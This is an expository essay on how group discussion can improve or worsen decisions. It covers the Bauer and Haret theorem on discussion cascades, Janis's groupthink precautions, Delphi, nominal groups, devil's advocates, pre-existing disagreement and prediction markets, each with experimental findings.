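Discussion can also make a group's answer worse before making it better. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) prove a theorem about how this happens in very large groups. Their model has two options, A and B, and a fixed set of equally important facts, most of which favour A. Each person starts with a random sample of the facts and supports the option that most of those facts favour. The group then votes. Anyone who disagrees with the result reveals all the facts they have for their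 own side, everyone accepts these facts, and the group votes again. This continues until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have no new facts to reveal.

Discussion can turn a correct majority into a unanimous mistake. In a small example, five facts favour A and four favour B, so A is the right choice. Two people each know two facts for A and one for B, and a third knows the other three, one for A and two for B. The first vote is 2 to 1 for A. The third person dissents and reveals the two facts for B. The other two now know two facts for A and three for B, so they switch. Since everyone now agrees on B, nobody has a reason to mention the facts for A.

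Suppose a very large group has 100 facts to draw on, 60 favouring A and 40 favouring B. Each person starts with an odd number of facts, so nobody is undecided. The initial majority is almost certainly right, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. But the minority is so large that its members together know all 40 facts for B, and they reveal every one. The outcome then depends on how much each person knew at the start.

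| Facts each person starts with | First vote | After the dissenters speak | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | A | B, unanimously | B (wrong) |
| 41 to 63 | A | B, with some people still for A | A (right) |
| 69 to 79 | A | A | A (right) |

With 39 facts or fewer, nobody can know more than 39 facts for A, so the 40 facts for B persuade everyone. With 41 to 63, most people switch to B, but a few happen to know more than 40 facts for A and hold out. They are now the dissenters, so they reveal all 60 facts for A, and the group returns to the right answer. With 69 to 79, most people know enough for A to stay with it throughout. (The proof leaves the outcome open for 65 and 67 facts. Above 80, nobody supports B in the first place.)

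In the theorem, the group recovers over a wide range, but Bauer and Haret admit that the unfavourable range is perhaps more realistic. For discussion to succeed, each person must start out knowing more facts than there are in favour of the worse option. The more evenly the facts are divided, the more each person must know. If the split is 60 to 40, each person must know more than 40% of all the relevant facts before the discussion begins. If it is 90 to 10, just over 10% is enough.

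The bad outcome also depends on an odd rule about who speaks. Supporters of A say nothing while A is winning, so the first round contains only arguments for B. In a real meeting, the majority would reply, and in the experiments on group polarisation they supplied most of the arguments. If both sides revealed everything in the first round, the whole group would know all 100 facts and choose A. Bauer and Haret also acknowledge that their model leaves out strategic behaviour and the ability to reject evidence. The theorem shows that a group can abandon a correct answer even when all its members are honest and open-minded and every fact they mention is true, but it does not show that most discussions go wrong.

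Bauer and Haret suggest that discussions should allow more than one round of replies, since a single round may end just after the group has switched to the wrong option. This would help groups in the middle row of the table, but not those in the first row, whose discussion has already ended in unanimous agreement.

In simulations, Bauer and Haret also made the facts for one option, A or B, easier to find than those for the other. Groups whose members started with few facts did much better when the facts for A were somewhat harder to find. Supporters of A then began as a minority, so they spoke first, and their evidence usually settled the matter in one round. When the facts for A were very hard to find, hardly anyone supported A at the start, and the group agreed on B without discussion.

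## Which ways of running a discussion reduce error?

The right procedure depends on which fault a group has. An extra round of replies cannot help a group that already agrees, and a secret ballot cannot help members who have already talked one another into a mistake.

### Janis's precautions

Janis's 1982 book recommends nine ways to prevent groupthink. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists them and reviews the research on Janis's theory. The table combines two of the nine because both bring in people from outside the group.

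| Precaution | Fault it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The leader encourages every member to criticise | Self-censorship | Some support from hidden-profile experiments |
| The leader states no preference at the start | Members adopting the leader's view | Several experiments found wider discussion, but not better decisions |
| Separate groups with different leaders work on the same question | One group's early error deciding the outcome | Indirect, from the separate groups that Navajas and colleagues averaged |
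| The group splits into subgroups | One line of thought dominating | Mainly the example of the missile crisis |
| Members consult trusted associates, and outside experts challenge the group | Insulation | Historical cases and one experiment on insulation |
| Someone acts as devil's advocate at every meeting | Lack of open dissent | Many experiments, with mixed results |
| The group spends extra time on rivals' warning signals | Stereotypes of opponents | Rose lists no direct test |
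| The group holds a second-chance meeting before it announces a decision | Hasty or false agreement | Rose lists no direct test |

In 1995, Neck and Moorhead called the scarcity of research on these precautions "startling". Two years earlier, Aldag and Fuller had complained that articles kept recommending remedies for groupthink despite the problems with the theory. But a precaution can work even if Janis was wrong about why groups fail, and researchers with no interest in groupthink have tested some of these ideas more thoroughly.

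Experiments on hidden profiles give some support for encouraging criticism. Sunstein describes studies in which people first did a task that called for either getting along or thinking critically. Those who had practised critical thinking were much more likely to tell the group what they alone knew.

The precautions also have drawbacks. Bringing in outside experts makes it harder to keep a secret. If people choose to form subgroups with those who agree with them, each subgroup may polarise.

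### Private judgements before discussion

If members write down their answers before anyone speaks, later speakers cannot copy earlier ones. In the hiring committee, a majority of eleven separate votes was wrong about a third as often as a cascade.

The group needs to hold the ballot before the discussion. If Janis was right that members of cohesive groups suppress their critical thoughts without meaning to, they may have no doubts left to report by the end.

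In the nominal group technique, which Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed in the early 1970s, members make estimates alone, discuss them, and then make final estimates alone. The organiser combines these final estimates. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, cite one earlier study in which the technique was more accurate than an open meeting and another that found no difference.

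Asking members for an early choice may also do harm, since people in the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues tended to stick to their first choice. When members know different facts, it may be safer to have them write down those facts before they say which option they prefer.

### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, members of a panel answer the same questions several times without meeting. They remain anonymous and receive a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. This reduces reputational pressure and prevents the most talkative person from dominating.

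In the version Graefe and Armstrong tested, each person typed an estimate into a computer, with upper and lower bounds, and could add comments. Once everyone had answered, the software showed them all the estimates and comments, along with the mean, median and standard deviation. Each person then answered again, and the median of these second answers became the group's answer.

One question was what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that 4.1% were in 1900. Suppose five people answer 6, 9, 12, 20 and 33, and one comments that people now live longer and have fewer children. After reading the summary, they answer 9, 11, 12, 15 and 18. The median is still 12, but the range has shrunk from 27 points to 9. The closer agreement may be worth something if people moved because of the comment, but it is worth nothing if they moved because they didn't want to be far from the middle.

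Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods using 227 students in 44 groups, with 11 groups for each method. Each group answered ten questions.

| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Open meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of open meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi did significantly better than meetings on two questions and significantly worse on none. It was also the only method that significantly improved on the average of members' first estimates, which is the test of whether a procedure adds anything.

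Earlier research also slightly favours Delphi. A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found Delphi more accurate than unstructured groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Graefe and Armstrong left out papers that did not test numerical estimates, which left three studies in favour of Delphi, one against, and two ties. But Sunstein cites research in which open discussion did better than Delphi on general-knowledge questions, apparently because people corrected one another's errors.

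These tests may understate the value of anonymity. The students had no boss in the room and little reason to fear disapproval, so their meetings had less of the social pressure that Delphi is meant to reduce. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in organisations with a hierarchy.

Delphi's main weakness is that it can produce agreement for its own sake. Some organisers repeat the rounds until the answers are close enough together, which gives panellists a reason to move towards the middle just to finish. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, consider Delphi under-used but warn that it may lead to conformity. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the Zurich students' estimates moved closer together after they saw one another's answers, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. Fixing the number of rounds in advance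 would remove one incentive to conform. Sunstein reports that Delphi works better when panellists see one another's reasons as well as the numbers.

People also like Delphi less than talking. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, participants rated nominal groups best on most measures, including satisfaction and effectiveness. An organisation may ignore an accurate answer if its members dislike the method that produced it.

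### Appointed critics and real dissenters

Anonymity can protect people who disagree, but it doesn't help when nobody disagrees. Janis's solution was a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option. He thought the role had worked well in the missile crisis, when Kennedy gave it to his brother Robert.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) contains her account of two experiments on this question. In the first, which she began in 1998, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The experimenters controlled the messages, so that each participant saw either three people who agreed or two who agreed and one who argued for a high sum. The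 dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original opinion, so the appointed critic had apparently helped them convince themselves that they were right.

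One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. An accomplice typed the same script in every condition. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could to a management problem.

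Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. Even the devil's advocate who believed the arguments had no such effect, although the only difference was that the experimenter had asked that person to take the role. Nemeth suggests that people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a role, and that someone playing a role doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter.

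These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading messages on a screen, not whether groups made correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that facing a dissenting opinion alone may differ from discussing it in a group, and more creative solutions are not necessarily better.

Appointed critics look more useful in studies of decision quality. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), groups of middle managers working on strategic plans made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they simply sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry, in which the critic attacks the first plan and proposes an alternative, also led to better decisions than seeking consensus. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research found both techniques better than relying on experts without any organised conflict.

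The findings are compatible, because an appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a real dissenter. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested real disagreement and devil's advocates in one experiment with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were divided, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look mainly for information that supported their preference, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

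Appointed critics also take time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups. In it, devil's advocacy led to better planning assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but groups took longer to finish their plans.

A more serious risk is that the role becomes a ritual. Sunstein notes that a devil's advocate gains nothing by winning the argument and so tends to give up once the others have replied. The group can then tell itself that it has considered the objections. A group may also skip the exercise when it most needs it. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that American intelligence agencies had formal ways to challenge their assumptions, including devil's advocates, but did not use them on Iraq because they were so sure it had weapons of mass destruction.

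A group can make the devil's advocate role more serious by demanding more work. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company that, after deciding on each share purchase, spends several days writing a memo against it. The memo's writers must then defend it under questioning. This is an example rather than a test, and Nemeth's results are a reason to doubt that an assigned memo would work as well as a colleague who believed the purchase was a mistake.

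### Groups that disagree from the start

Stasser and Titus found that divided groups were no better than united ones at solving hidden profiles. But they tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and members did not always form the intended preferences. In their 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked people which candidate they preferred, then assigned them to groups based on their answers.

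Groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and the others each had four good and six bad. Each member knew all four good points of each weaker candidate but only two of the six bad ones, and all three bad points of the best candidate but only three of the seven good ones. To each member, the best candidate therefore looked worse than the other three.

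| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member preferred a wrong candidate. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates. Groups with disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. Having to argue about their preferences apparently stopped these groups from settling on a candidate before examining the evidence.

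The improvement from 7% to 26% would not have been statistically significant if one more of the like-minded groups had succeeded. The improvement to 62% is much more certain, but it partly reflects having someone in the group to argue for the right answer.

Exchanging facts was not enough to ensure that groups chose the best candidate. The case contained 40 facts, of which 16 were shared and 24 unshared. Divided groups mentioned about 28 facts, so they must have mentioned at least 12 unshared ones on average, even if they covered all the shared ones. In a simple count of good and bad points, about six unshared facts, spread evenly over the candidates, would have brought the best candidate level with the others. Yet 74% of the divided groups in which nobody initially preferred that candidate chose someone else.

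A group can use this result only if it knows what its members think before they talk, which is another reason to record private judgements. If the ballot shows that everybody agrees, the chair could bring in someone with a different view. That takes time and may cause friction, and the effort is wasted if the group was right.

### Known experts and shared rewards

*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that groups should encourage real dissent by giving roles to people with different knowledge, rather than by appointing people to play the critic. This helps groups avoid neglecting facts that only some members know, because members who know that a colleague has special information have a reason to ask for it.

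Sunstein describes an experiment in which each member of a three-person group received extra information about one of three murder suspects. When the experimenters told the whole group who knew most about which suspect, the usual bias towards shared facts fell substantially. It fell much less when they only told each member privately of their own expertise. Sunstein adds that the effect of such roles on hidden profiles is "not huge". Assigning roles also requires the organiser to know who has relevant knowledge, and people may trust a recognised expert who is wrong.

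It can also help to tell members that the problem has a definite answer. Groups working on a murder mystery did far better when told they had enough clues to determine who was guilty than when asked for the most likely suspect. Telling members this is honest only if the evidence settles the question, which it rarely does in hiring.

Rewarding people for the group's success can discourage cascades, because it gives each person a reason to add evidence instead of copying. Hung and Plott ran a version of the urn experiment in which each person gained $2 if the majority's answer was right and lost $2 if it was wrong, whatever that person had said. People announced the colour they had privately drawn 92% of the time, compared with 65% when they were paid mainly for agreeing with the majority.

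Rewarding the group for a correct answer may work less well outside the laboratory. The participants were given their private evidence, but someone who spends a week finding evidence does all that work for only a share of the reward. The organiser must also be able to check the group's answer, and a reward cannot help members who do not realise that what they know is important.

### Prediction markets

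In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome by trading contracts. A contract might pay $1 if a claim turns out true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the claim is 80% likely expects to gain by buying the contract for less than 80 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price can serve as the group's estimate of how likely the claim is.

Suppose three people have separate sources, each of which doubles the odds that the claim is true. The contract starts at 50 cents, and an automatic dealer raises the price as people buy. Ann buys until the price reaches 67 cents, or odds of 2 to 1. Bob sees the rise and infers that Ann had good evidence. Adding his own source, he puts the odds at 4 to 1 and buys until the price is 80 cents. Carol does the same and raises the price to 89 cents, or odds of 8 to 1. The price now reflects all three sources, although nobody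 has said what they know. Because it can move by small amounts, it also reflects how strong each person's evidence was, which a yes-or-no vote would have hidden.

Sunstein argues that markets tend to correct individual errors, while deliberation tends to amplify them. People can profit by trading on what they know, which gives them a reason to reveal it, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by moving it. He notes that markets forecast the 2004 American presidential election very accurately and predicted all eight major Oscar winners in 2005.

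A market can forecast well without being better than the alternatives, though. According to Graefe and Armstrong, the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than 74% of 964 individual polls in five presidential elections. The markets' advantage disappeared when other researchers averaged the polls and adjusted them to reduce the swings.

Prediction markets have not done very well in controlled tests either. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, markets were significantly less accurate than open meetings on three of the ten questions and significantly more accurate on none. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than the average of members' first estimates.

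The experiment was a hard test for markets because the students mostly had the same general knowledge, which left little private information to combine. Each market also had only a few traders and paid the best individuals, while the other methods rewarded the most accurate groups. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports that markets did as well as Delphi in a field experiment on long-term forecasts, and that they seemed most useful when several members had valid information. Sunstein's argument should apply in that situation, but he expected markets to do better, and here they only matched Delphi.

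Traders in a market can also count the same evidence more than once. If Ann, Bob and Carol have all read the same report but each thinks the others have separate sources, they will still push the price to 89 cents, when the evidence justifies only 67. Someone who noticed the mistake could make money by selling, but a small market inside a company may have no such trader. Traders cannot see one another's reasons, so they cannot easily find out that they are relying on the same report.

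Participants in Graefe and Armstrong's prediction markets found them harder than the other methods and were the least satisfied. Outsiders can also misunderstand the results. During the 2008 financial crisis, a contract on whether the American government would approve a bail-out traded at $80 out of $100, which implied an 80% chance of approval, but a financial journalist misreported this as 80% of the traders expecting it to happen.

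A prediction market also needs an outcome that somebody can eventually check. Traders can bet on whether a jury will award more than $1 million, but no later event will show whether the award was the right amount.
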